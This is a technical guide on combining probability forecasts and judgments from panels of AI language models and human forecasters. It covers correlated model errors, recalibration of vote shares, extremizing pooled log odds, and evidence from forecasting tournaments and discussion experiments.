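Models from different developers can make similar errors when forecasting events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent models.

That figure overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because Spiro defined an error as the probability minus the outcome. Suppose each event in a series has an 80% chance, and every agent independently says 70% or 90% at random. The agents' mistakes about the probability are unrelated, but all of them miss by a wide margin whenever an event fails to happen, so their errors measured against outcomes have a correlation of 0.94. On Spiro's questions, the human forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183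 for the models. If 0.084 is roughly the part of the models' scores that nobody could have predicted, removing it leaves their errors with a correlation of about 0.5. The three models would then count as about 1.5 agents, still far fewer than three.

Most other measurements use questions with known answers, where this problem doesn't arise in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. On the main dataset, the mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94%. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a defensible reading. But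 on a separate test with fixed answers, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, so ambiguity can't be the main explanation.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges (five small open models, each with two prompts) had a mean error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar overlap in errors among 21 judges of product labels.

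| Panel | Number of agents | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: several models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

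Using models from different developers reduces correlation less reliably than one might expect. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Rewording the prompt or changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

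One reason may be that strong models fail on the same hard questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones, so mixing the two raised the effective number. Mixing didn't always raise accuracy, because a larger effective number can't make up for members that are often wrong. On one dataset, the mixed panel reached 91.5% by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models. On another, the mixed panel led by 71.3% to 68.0%.

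Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### When vote share is too low or too high

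When agents answer questions instead of forecasting events, builders often report the vote share as the panel's confidence, but this can overstate how likely the answer is to be right. In Kohli's panel, all nine models agreed on 319 items, a vote share of 100%, and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The vote share can also be far too low. Suppose twenty agents attempt an arithmetic problem, eight of them answer 42, and the other twelve give twelve different numbers. The vote share for 42 is 40%, but 42 is very likely right, because eight agents would rarely reach the same wrong number through separate errors.

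Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, studied both problems together. They attribute underconfident vote shares to scattered wrong answers, and overconfident ones to agents that influence one another and settle on the same wrong answer. They built twenty agents by combining four open models with five prompts, and tested them on five benchmarks covering trivia, common misconceptions, expert multiple-choice questions, grade-school mathematics and hard reasoning puzzles.

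The agents worked in five arrangements:

- In the independent arrangement, no agent saw another's answer.
- In debate, every agent saw all the others' answers and could then revise its own.
- In a chain, each agent saw the answers of those before it.
- In a hub arrangement, one agent saw the answers of all the others, who worked separately.
- In a tree, answers passed upward through layers of agents.

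The panel's answer was always the most common one. As a measure of confidence, vote share was mostly too low on trivia and mathematics and too high on misconceptions. Agents' influence on each other can't be the only cause of overconfidence, since independent agents can share a misconception from their training data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, found GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently choosing the same wrong answers to science questions without contact.

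Averaged over the whole grid, raw vote share had an ECE of 18.0 points, or 0.180 on the scale used earlier. Independent panels also averaged 18.0, so keeping agents apart isn't enough to make vote share a well-calibrated probability. Debate had the lowest ECE, at 14.6, and chains had the highest, at 19.5.

Simple recalibration removes much of the error. It replaces each vote share with the rate at which past panels with the same share were right. Huang and colleagues tried three standard ways of fitting the curve that relates vote share to accuracy.

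| Confidence in the panel's answer | Mean ECE (points) | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 18.0 | 0.728 |
| Platt scaling | 8.2 | 0.728 |
| Isotonic regression (any rising curve) | 7.7 | 0.717 |
| Scaling-binning (a fitted curve, then averages within bins) | 7.0 | 0.726 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 0.836 |

Recalibration leaves the AUROC almost unchanged because it gives panels with the same vote share the same confidence. Huang and colleagues designed their own method, CAGE-CAL, to tell such panels apart.

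### What the graph method adds

For each question, CAGE-CAL needs two runs of the same agents, one in the chosen arrangement and one without communication. It turns each run into a graph whose nodes are the agents. Links between agents record who could see whose answer, and how often each pair was right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. Further links join groups of agents with the same model, prompt or answer. A neural network takes both graphs and the difference between them as input, and estimates the chance that the panel's answer is right.

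CAGE-CAL lowers the ECE by only 1.4 points compared with the best simple recalibration, but it improves discrimination much more, raising the AUROC by about 0.11. Most of that gain comes from the reasoning puzzles, where the AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90, and the expert questions, where it rises from 0.62 to 0.78. The AUROC barely changes on mathematics. Better discrimination would matter to a builder who wants to send doubtful answers to a human.

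The matched run without communication, which the method is named after, contributes little of the improvement. Huang and colleagues added the components one at a time. A model that used only summary statistics of the panel had an AUROC of 0.748, and a network that took the graph of the actual run as input reached 0.813. Adding the matched run raised the AUROC to 0.819, and adding the group links raised it to 0.826. A training objective that penalized miscalibration raised it to the final 0.836 and produced most of the remaining improvement in ECE.

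It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling dependence, because the graph includes an encoding of each agent's answer, which may let the network identify kinds of question on which panels do badly. Each benchmark had only 100 test questions, and the reported margins reflect repeated runs on those questions, so they don't show how results would vary with new ones. The method still performed well when Huang and colleagues tested it on an arrangement they had left out of training, with an average ECE of 6.6 points.

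Their analysis of the agents' errors may be more useful to most builders. Sharing a prompt raised the correlation between two agents by less than one point, which fits Kohli's finding that rewording prompts doesn't make errors independent. Sharing a model raised it by about ten points, but an effect that large is hard to reconcile with the same regression, in which sharing a model explained none of the variation. Working in a chain raised it by about 18 points and debate by about 12. A later section explains how discussion creates this dependence.

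### Estimating overlap and choosing the panel

The builder can estimate overlap by running every candidate agent on the same resolved questions, with no agent seeing another's answers. The questions should resemble those the panel will face, and events should have resolved after the models' training data ends. In Kohli's data the effective number stabilized by about 200 questions, but his models were wrong about a third of the time. A more accurate panel needs more questions, because an agent that errs on 5% of them makes only ten errors in 200, too few to show which agents' errors coincide.

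For questions with a known answer, the builder scores each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, computes the correlation for every pair, and puts the mean into the formula. If there are many possible answers, checking whether agents make the same mistake also helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and computes the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For event forecasts, the builder can measure error as the agent's probability minus a good market price from the time of the forecast, which is better than subtracting the outcome. Errors in the market price will still inflate the correlation, but usually by much less than the outcomes do.

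The mean correlation may not reveal that some agents are near-copies of one another. Suppose nine agents always make identical errors and a tenth is independent of them. The mean correlation is 0.8, so a plain average of the ten counts as about 1.2 independent agents. If the builder averages the nine first, then weights that result and the tenth agent equally, the panel counts as two. The builder can therefore benefit from checking the full table of correlations, grouping agents that nearly duplicate one another, and pooling within groups before pooling across them. Running each agent twice shows how much a repeat sample adds, which gives a baseline for judging whether a different model is worth its cost.

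The builder should also log which sources each agent used. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting evidence overlap alongside model diversity, and describes work in which giving agents separate evidence avoided herding. If agents that run their own searches keep finding the same pages, assigning them different sources may help more than adding another model. The builder can test this by running the same models once with shared search results and once with separate ones, then comparing the correlations and the scores.

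With a handful of candidates, the builder can score every possible panel, as Aitchison and colleagues did. With more, the builder can start from the best agent and keep adding whichever one most improves the pooled Brier score. The effective number shouldn't decide the choice by itself, because an agent that guesses at random also has independent errors. If the panel reports a vote share, the builder should fit its recalibration curve separately for each kind of question and each arrangement, since the same share can be too low in one and too high in another.

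The last step is to compare the chosen panel with the best single agent and with a cheaper panel, using questions that weren't used to choose the panel. The comparison should treat each question as one observation, however many agents voted on it. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as a separate observation, a difference between two sets of responses looked statistically significant in 79% of their resampled tests on one category of questions, against 52% when they counted each question once. The builder can get an interval for the difference in score by resampling the questions many times, keeping questions about the same event together. If that interval includes zero, it makes sense to use the cheaper option.

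## Deciding whether to make the pooled probability more or less extreme

Once a builder has pooled the agents' probabilities, one more adjustment is available. Extremizing multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d:

adjusted log odds = d × pooled log odds

A factor d above 1 moves the probability away from 50%, while a factor below 1 moves it toward 50%, which some statisticians call anti-extremizing. A probability of exactly 50% stays the same for any d. For the panel of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, whose logarithmic pool is 0.760, d = 2 gives 0.909 and d = 0.5 gives 0.640.

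### Why a pool can be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace the problem to noise and to missing evidence.

Noise in the agents' estimates can pull their mean toward 50%, because an error toward the nearer end of the probability scale changes the probability less than an equal log-odds error the other way. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two agents misjudge it by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, so that one gives 98.8% and the other 80.9%. The mean of their probabilities is 89.9%, while averaging their log odds and converting back gives 95%. This kind of noise is therefore a reason to extremize the plain mean, but not the median and arguably not the logarithmic pool.

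An agent that has read only a few articles knows there is more to find, so it gives a less extreme probability. That is sensible for one agent, but several agents that have read different articles have more evidence between them than any one of them allowed for. If they all say 60% for different reasons, someone who had heard all the reasons could be much more confident. This is also why a linear pool of calibrated agents is underconfident.

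Baron and colleagues point out that the median can help separate the two effects. A builder can fit separate factors for the mean and the median, and noise should raise only the factor for the mean.

If a language model habitually hedges toward 50%, a factor above 1 will help even with a single agent. A fitted factor corrects for both this hedging and the effects of pooling, so a high factor doesn't prove that the agents hold different evidence.

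### From identical evidence to independent evidence

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) uses a coin puzzle to show why no single extremizing factor can be right for every panel. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip land heads, so each estimates 2/3. The right pooled answer is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched separate flips. The two forecasts alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

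The same reasoning gives the usual range for d. A 50% prior has log odds of zero, so a calibrated agent's log odds, ℓᵢ, are simply the weight of the evidence it holds. If all n agents hold the same evidence, they all report the same ℓ. The right total is ℓ, which is already the mean, so d = 1. If their evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, the weights add up:

total = Σ ℓᵢ = n × (mean of the ℓᵢ)

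so d = n. In the coin puzzle each forecaster's log odds are ln 2. With separate flips the total is 2 ln 2 = ln 4, which is a probability of 4/5. For the panel of three, the range runs from 0.76 if the agents share all their evidence to 0.97 if they share none.

The effective number of agents can't be used in place of the factor d. If two calibrated agents have independent signals and are each right 70% of the time, their errors measured against outcomes have a correlation of 0.84. The effective number of agents is therefore about 1.09, but the correct d is 2.

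Satopää and colleagues built a model for the cases in between. It treats the evidence about an event as a large pool of small pieces, positive if they point toward "yes" and negative if they point toward "no". The event happens if the total is positive. Each agent sees only the sum of its own subset and states the correct probability given that sum. In the simplest version, each agent's subset is a fraction δ of the pool, and any two agents have a fraction λ of their evidence in common.

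The model works on the probit scale, which converts a probability into a distance in standard deviations on a normal curve. It behaves much like the log-odds scale, but the factors aren't interchangeable. The best forecast that anyone could make from the agents' probabilities multiplies their average probit by

γ√(1−δ) / √(1−γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n−1)λ)

How far to adjust the pooled probability depends on how much the agents know as well as on how much of their evidence they share. For the panel of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the average probit corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Suppose each agent uses a fifth of the evidence. The pooled probability stays at 0.75 if their evidence overlaps completely, but rises to 0.77 with 90% overlap and 0.86 with 50% overlap. If each agent instead uses half of the evidence, still with 50% overlap, it rises to 0.93. Two agents who hold different halves of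 the evidence would together know the outcome for certain.

Under the model, if the agents are calibrated and the prior is 50%, someone who held all their evidence would more often than not give a more extreme probability than the one obtained by averaging their probits. Extremizing would still make the pooled probability less accurate on many questions. When ten runs of one AI model read the same search results, their evidence overlaps almost completely, and the recommended adjustment is close to zero.

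### When the pool should move the other way

Shared evidence usually reduces how much the pooled probability should be extremized, but it can mean that the probability should be made less extreme instead. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens.

In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so their starting probability is 0.50. Each then looks at two past loans. The first analyst sees two defaults and says 0.75. The second sees one default and says 0.50. The average of their estimates is 0.625.

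If the two analysts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right pooled probability is 0.667. If one loan was in both samples, it must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. The analysts then saw only three loans between them, two of which defaulted, and the right probability is 0.60. The average is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice. The logarithmic pool gives 0.634, and the best factor for multiplying its log odds is 1.26 with separate loans and 0.74 with a shared one.

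So d can fall below 1 even when every forecaster is calibrated, and the range from 1 to n is only a guide. But d doesn't always fall below 1. If both analysts had said 0.75 and shared one loan, the right pooled probability would have been 0.80, which is more extreme than their average.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a pooling rule built on these ideas with three machine-learning models, none of them language models. The data covered roughly a million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The fitted rule moved the average away from the base rate in about 80% of cases and toward it in the rest. It narrowly had the best log loss in both tests. On the loans it scored 0.2327, against 0.2347 for the plain average and 0.2329 for a simpler rule that takes a weighted sum of log odds. The tests show that both directions occur in practice, but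 not that the more elaborate rule's improvement justifies its added complexity.

A more common reason for d to be below 1 is that the agents are overconfident. Overconfidence matters most when agents judge answers instead of forecasting events, and a later section describes a fitted discount for two debating agents. Multiplying log odds by a positive number can't move a probability from above 50% to below it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 Codex reviewers gave solutions an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. Correcting an error like that requires shifting the log odds as well as scaling them.

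### A factor for a panel with no track record

A builder with no resolved questions can't fit d and rarely knows how much evidence the agents share. Neyman and Roughgarden, whose work on scoring rules came up earlier, approached this as a worst-case problem in another paper, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* The builder picks a pooling method, and then an adversary picks the pattern of shared and private evidence that makes the method do as badly as possible. Applied to log odds, the factor that holds up best is

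d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor is about 1.29 for two agents, 1.42 for three, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. It approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of agents grows. For a single agent it is exactly 1, so the formula leaves the forecast unchanged.

| Factor for the panel of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three agents hold the same evidence | 0.76 |
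| 1.42 | Worst case for three agents | 0.84 |
| √3 | Worst case for a very large panel | 0.88 |
| 3 | The agents' evidence is independent | 0.97 |

The formula rests on some strong assumptions. The adversary may only choose patterns in which extra agents bring diminishing returns. That is plausible for most panels, but it fails when two facts mean little separately but settle the question together. The proof measures success by squared distance from what someone with all the evidence would say. It covers estimates of a numerical quantity, such as a price, so applying the formula to log odds is an extrapolation. Neyman has said that the factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspects that panels whose forecasts are close together should extremize less, since close agreement suggests overlapping evidence.

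### Moving away from the base rate

Multiplying log odds by d treats 50% as everyone's starting point, which is wrong for many events. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, which falls on roughly one day in ten. A 40% forecast there is further from the base rate than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

The repair is to measure the pooled log odds from those of the base rate, L₀, and stretch only the difference:

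adjusted log odds = L₀ + d × (pooled log odds − L₀)

Suppose three agents' forecasts of rain in Phoenix pool to 40%. With d = 1.42, moving the forecast away from 50% lowers it to 36%, while moving it away from a base rate of 10% raises it to 58%. Using the base rate makes more sense if the agents started from 10% and found separate reasons to expect rain.

Both versions have done well on human forecasts. The table covers 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 36% of which resolved "yes". All the pools gave more weight to recent forecasts.

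| Pool | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, d = 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, d from the formula, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Logarithmic pool, d from the formula, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

It is encouraging that the formula matched the factor of 1.55, the best one in hindsight, without using any outcomes. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because it relies on a base rate that nobody knew until the questions resolved. A builder can instead use the base rate from earlier questions if it has been steady and the new questions come from the same source. A base rate from last year's sports questions could badly distort forecasts about new laws.

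### What the forecasting tournaments found

Much of extremizing's reputation comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. The project clearly beat the other teams. According to Satopää and colleagues, studies of its data generally found that extremizing improved the average forecast.

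Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their overlap model on forecasts from 44 of the project's superforecasters, covering 123 events. The model estimated how much each forecaster knew, and how much their knowledge overlapped, from the forecasts alone. An earlier version of their paper (2014) gives Brier scores of 0.132 for the plain mean, 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.123 for the model. Most of the model's advantage over the logarithmic pool came from better calibration. But only 23 of the events happened, so a few surprises could have changed the ranking, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

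Satopää and colleagues say that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing, and Lichtendahl and colleagues cite the same finding from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on the project. The natural explanation is that team members had already shared what they knew, which left little unshared evidence for extremizing to account for.

The finding is plausible but hard to interpret, partly because superforecasters differed from other volunteers in skill as well as teamwork. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly also needed less extremizing, which Satopää and colleagues regard as consistent with their model. Yet in the model, more knowledge calls for more extremizing unless the overlap in forecasters' knowledge also rises. And the 44 superforecasters' forecasts improved when the model extremized them, possibly because the test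 used only forecasts from each question's first three days, when team members may not have shared much yet.

The tournament gains may also have been partly luck. One expert has said in an interview that later data made the success of extremizing look like a fluke. The remark is secondhand and came without figures, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Extremizing a 95% forecast by √3 turns it into 99.4%. This improves log loss by 0.045 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.11 if it doesn't, so one failure cancels the gains from about 47 successes. A tournament with a hundred or so questions may contain only one or two such failures, or none.

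Adjusting the pooled probability can improve the expected Brier score even if the adjustment factor isn't exactly right. Moving a forecast from a to b improves the expected score whenever the true frequency is closer to b than to a. For the panel of three, moving from 0.76 to 0.88 helps if such events happen more often than the midpoint, 82% of the time.

### Two tests on language models

Researchers at Bridgewater's AI laboratory have tested √3 on language-model forecasts of events twice, with opposite results.

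In 2025, Alur and colleagues used extremizing to lower the AIA Forecaster's Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1140, for the mean of ten runs, to 0.1076. They fixed the factor in advance to avoid overfitting, which makes the result more credible. But 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, including its supervisor agent, so some of the improvement may come from the supervisor. That share is probably small, because multiplying the ten runs' mean log odds by √3, without the supervisor, scored 0.1085.

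Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Near 50% the adjustment hardly moves a forecast, and near 0 or 100% there is little to gain. In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for the system, well above √3, and 1.72 for the superforecasters who answered the same questions. The superforecasters' result is further evidence that adjusting skilled humans' pooled forecasts can help too.

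In the 2026 test, by contrast, Yuan and colleagues applied √3 to a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, and its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This test also used ForecastBench, with 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The paper reports no significance test, so it is safer to say that √3 failed to help than that it did harm.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests adjusted different things. The 2025 test extremized the mean of ten runs. The 2026 paper calls its input an ensemble mean in one place, but its method description and starting score both match a single run. A single run contains random error, which makes some of its forecasts too extreme. Averaging removes much of that error and moves the forecasts toward 50%, which leaves more room to extremize. This is consistent with the formula for d, which gives exactly 1 (no extremizing) when n = 1.

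The scores offer some support. The difference in score between a typical single run and the mean of ten reflects how much the runs disagree. It was 0.004 for the AIA Forecaster and 0.010 for the GPT-5.1 forecaster (whose ten-run mean scored 0.1417). The GPT-5.1 runs were therefore noisier, and making one of them more extreme would have magnified more error. Applying the √3 adjustment to the ten-run mean would test this directly, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that score.

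GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3, the OpenAI model that the AIA Forecaster ran on. Alur and colleagues show the AIA Forecaster making forecasts less extreme out of caution. In one case, it lowered the probability that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. GPT-5.1's prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference, because it included a warning that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging.

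A third possibility is that the GPT-5.1 forecasts were biased toward "yes". Multiplying every probability by the same number slightly below 1 improved the Brier score by 1.2%. If the forecasts were too high overall, moving them away from 50% would raise the ones above 50% when they should be lowered. The adjustment also made forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent with each other, a problem covered in a later section.

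These explanations could all be partly right, and the tests differ in too many ways to separate them. It seems clear, though, that builders can't treat √3 as a fixed property of language models. Separate evidence also seems unlikely to explain the 2025 gain. Ten runs of one model share their training and much of the evidence they find, so if separate evidence were the only reason to adjust, the best factor wouldn't be far above 1. The best factor was 2.27, which looks more like a correction for hedging, and a new model may hedge less.

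### Fitting the factor and checking it

With resolved questions, fitting d is an ordinary logistic regression. For each question the builder takes the pooled log odds as they stood before the outcome was known, clips extreme values, and finds the slope a and intercept b that minimize log loss in

adjusted log odds = a × pooled log odds + b

Platt scaling multiplies the pooled log odds by a fitted slope a and adds a fitted intercept b, which corrects a general lean toward "yes" or "no". Alur and colleagues show that extremizing is Platt scaling with a slope of d and an intercept of zero. Stretching away from a base rate is also a special case, with a = d and b = −(d − 1)L₀, where L₀ is the log odds of the base rate. The builder can therefore check what the intercept is doing by finding the one point that the fitted curve leaves unchanged, where the log odds equal b/(1 − a). With a slope of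 1.4 and an intercept of 0.23, that point is a probability of 36%. If it is far from the base rate, the intercept is probably correcting some bias in the agents.

A hundred questions may be too few to estimate the slope precisely. Suppose the pooled log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the best factor is 1.4. With 100 independent questions, the standard error is about 0.28, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 1.95 and includes 1, which would leave the pool unchanged. With 400 questions, the interval narrows to roughly 1.1 to 1.7. A builder with only a hundred questions should therefore move part of the way from 1 toward the fitted value. If there are no questions to fit on, d = 1 is a sensible default for repeated runs of one model, and the formula's factor is worth considering when the agents are calibrated and have been shown to use different evidence.

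The correction should be fitted to judgments from the same panel, on the same kind of question, as those it will adjust. On the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions, Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when Alur and colleagues fitted it on the other questions in the set. When fitted on a different benchmark, it scored 0.1104, which was still better than no correction but lost almost half the improvement. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, did worse in both cases, scoring 0.1097 and 0.1134. Event forecasts and judgments of answers need separate fits, because the first may require a factor above 1 and the second a factor below 1.

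The builder should then freeze the slope and intercept and test them on questions that opened after the last fitting question resolved. A random split would be too easy a test, as it is for learned weights. The builder should compare the adjusted pool's score with that of the unadjusted pool and, for a panel of several agents, with that of the pool adjusted by the formula's factor. Changing the model, prompt, search tool or number of runs is a reason to refit the slope and intercept.

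The most direct way to check the factor is to run the same regression on the adjusted forecasts from later questions. If the factor is right, the new slope should be close to 1. A slope of 0.7 means that the adjustment went too far, and multiplying the old factor by 0.7 gives a better one. If log loss worsens while the Brier score improves, this suggests that the factor helps in the middle of the scale but produces too many confident misses at the ends. A cap on the adjusted probability, such as 97%, may then work better than a smaller factor. If forecasts above 50% are too high while those below 50% are about right, the intercept should be corrected before the factor.

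A few bad misses or one good month is too little evidence to judge a factor. If the interval for the difference in score still includes zero after a few hundred later questions, the builder has no evidence that the adjustment helps and can safely go back to d = 1.

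## What discussion does to the confidence of human forecasting teams

Pooling and extremizing don't change each agent's judgment. A builder can also let the agents discuss a question before pooling. The longest record of how discussion affects stated confidence comes from people, and its findings seem to conflict. In a large forecasting tournament, people who worked in teams were more accurate and slightly less overconfident than people who worked alone. In laboratory experiments, people who discussed a question usually became more confident, whether or not they became more accurate.

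### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The tournament evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 geopolitical outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

The project randomly assigned people to conditions. In the first year, some worked alone and saw nobody else's forecasts. Others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. A third group joined online teams of up to 25 people and could exchange forecasts, news and reasons with their teammates. Some people in each condition also took about 45 minutes of probability training, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates and the danger of overconfidence. In the second year, the project cut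 the teams to at most 15 people. It also formed five separate teams of superforecasters, the 60 people who had performed best in the first year (the top 2%).

The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The tournament's scores sum the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would under the formula used so far, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

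| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members did better than people working alone in every period, and their lead grew as a question's closing date approached. Their discrimination was better in both years, but Mellers and colleagues report a calibration gain from teamwork only in the second. Members who posted more comments tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, though this may be because keen forecasters comment more.

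The superforecasters' scores are harder to interpret, because the project chose them for their skill. Their scores didn't fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year results had been mostly luck. But the superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in the regular teams. These data can't show how much of their lead came from talking to one another.

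In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) measured overconfidence in about 495,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. They compared the probability each person gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

| Condition | Average confidence | How often the favoured outcome happened | Overconfidence (points) |
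|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Team members in the tournament were also more confident than people working alone, by almost a point, but they were right about two points more often, so they were less overconfident. Training reduced overconfidence mostly by making people less sure. Its effect is better established than that of teams, because it reduced overconfidence by a statistically significant amount among people working alone, while neither of the matching comparisons between teams and individuals reached significance.

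Teams might be better calibrated partly because their forecasts contain less random error. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarizes a 2021 analysis by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, which found that teamwork greatly reduced noise at every stage of a question and that training reduced it slightly. Less noise means fewer overly extreme forecasts, even if nobody learns anything new about the event.

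### Talk that raises confidence without accuracy

In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) had people predict sports results, talk with others, and then make a final decision alone. Talking made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or discrimination.

Heath and Gonzalez also used dilemmas from research on group polarization, the tendency of a group to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view its members already favoured. Early studies called this a "risky shift" because groups often recommended bigger gambles than their members had chosen in private. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, people often didn't respond to arguments against their view, and even those who met unanimous disagreement frequently kept both their choice and their confidence. This conflicts with a common explanation of polarization,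 that members hear new arguments for the side they lean toward, because people moved by new arguments should also respond to opposing ones.

Heath and Gonzalez proposed instead that discussion makes people explain their choice, and that explaining it convinces them. In a preliminary test, people became more confident after working alone to build a case for their position. A discussion round that asks everyone to defend an answer could therefore raise confidence even if participants exchange no information.

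A more extreme view after discussion can be justified, since people who held different evidence ought to become more confident once they have shared it. Recording only the shift doesn't show whether this happened, so the polarization findings are weak evidence of overconfidence unless someone also checks whether the answers were correct.

Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, used questions whose answers could be checked. Medical Xpress' *Two heads are not always better than one* (2012) describes the procedure. The researchers asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. Everyone then saw estimates from other people or pairs and could revise their own. In each of the two rounds, participants started with a $30 bonus and lost $1 for each percentage point of error, so they had a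 good reason to take useful advice.

The pairs were more confident than the individuals and gave less weight to outside estimates. The pairs' first answers were marginally more accurate, but that lead disappeared after the revisions. If they had used outside estimates as much as the individuals did, their final answers would have been significantly better.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that pairs should take less advice than individuals because a pair's estimate already contains two people's views, so a pair should give one outsider's estimate a third of the weight. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the members of each pair had lost their independence by talking before either had settled on a number. The pairs' average error was 40.4 percentage points, while averaging the estimates of two people who had never talked gave an error of 34.4. To reach the right answers, the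 pairs would have needed to give an individual's estimate 52.9% of the weight, which means a pair's joint estimate deserved about as much weight as one person's.

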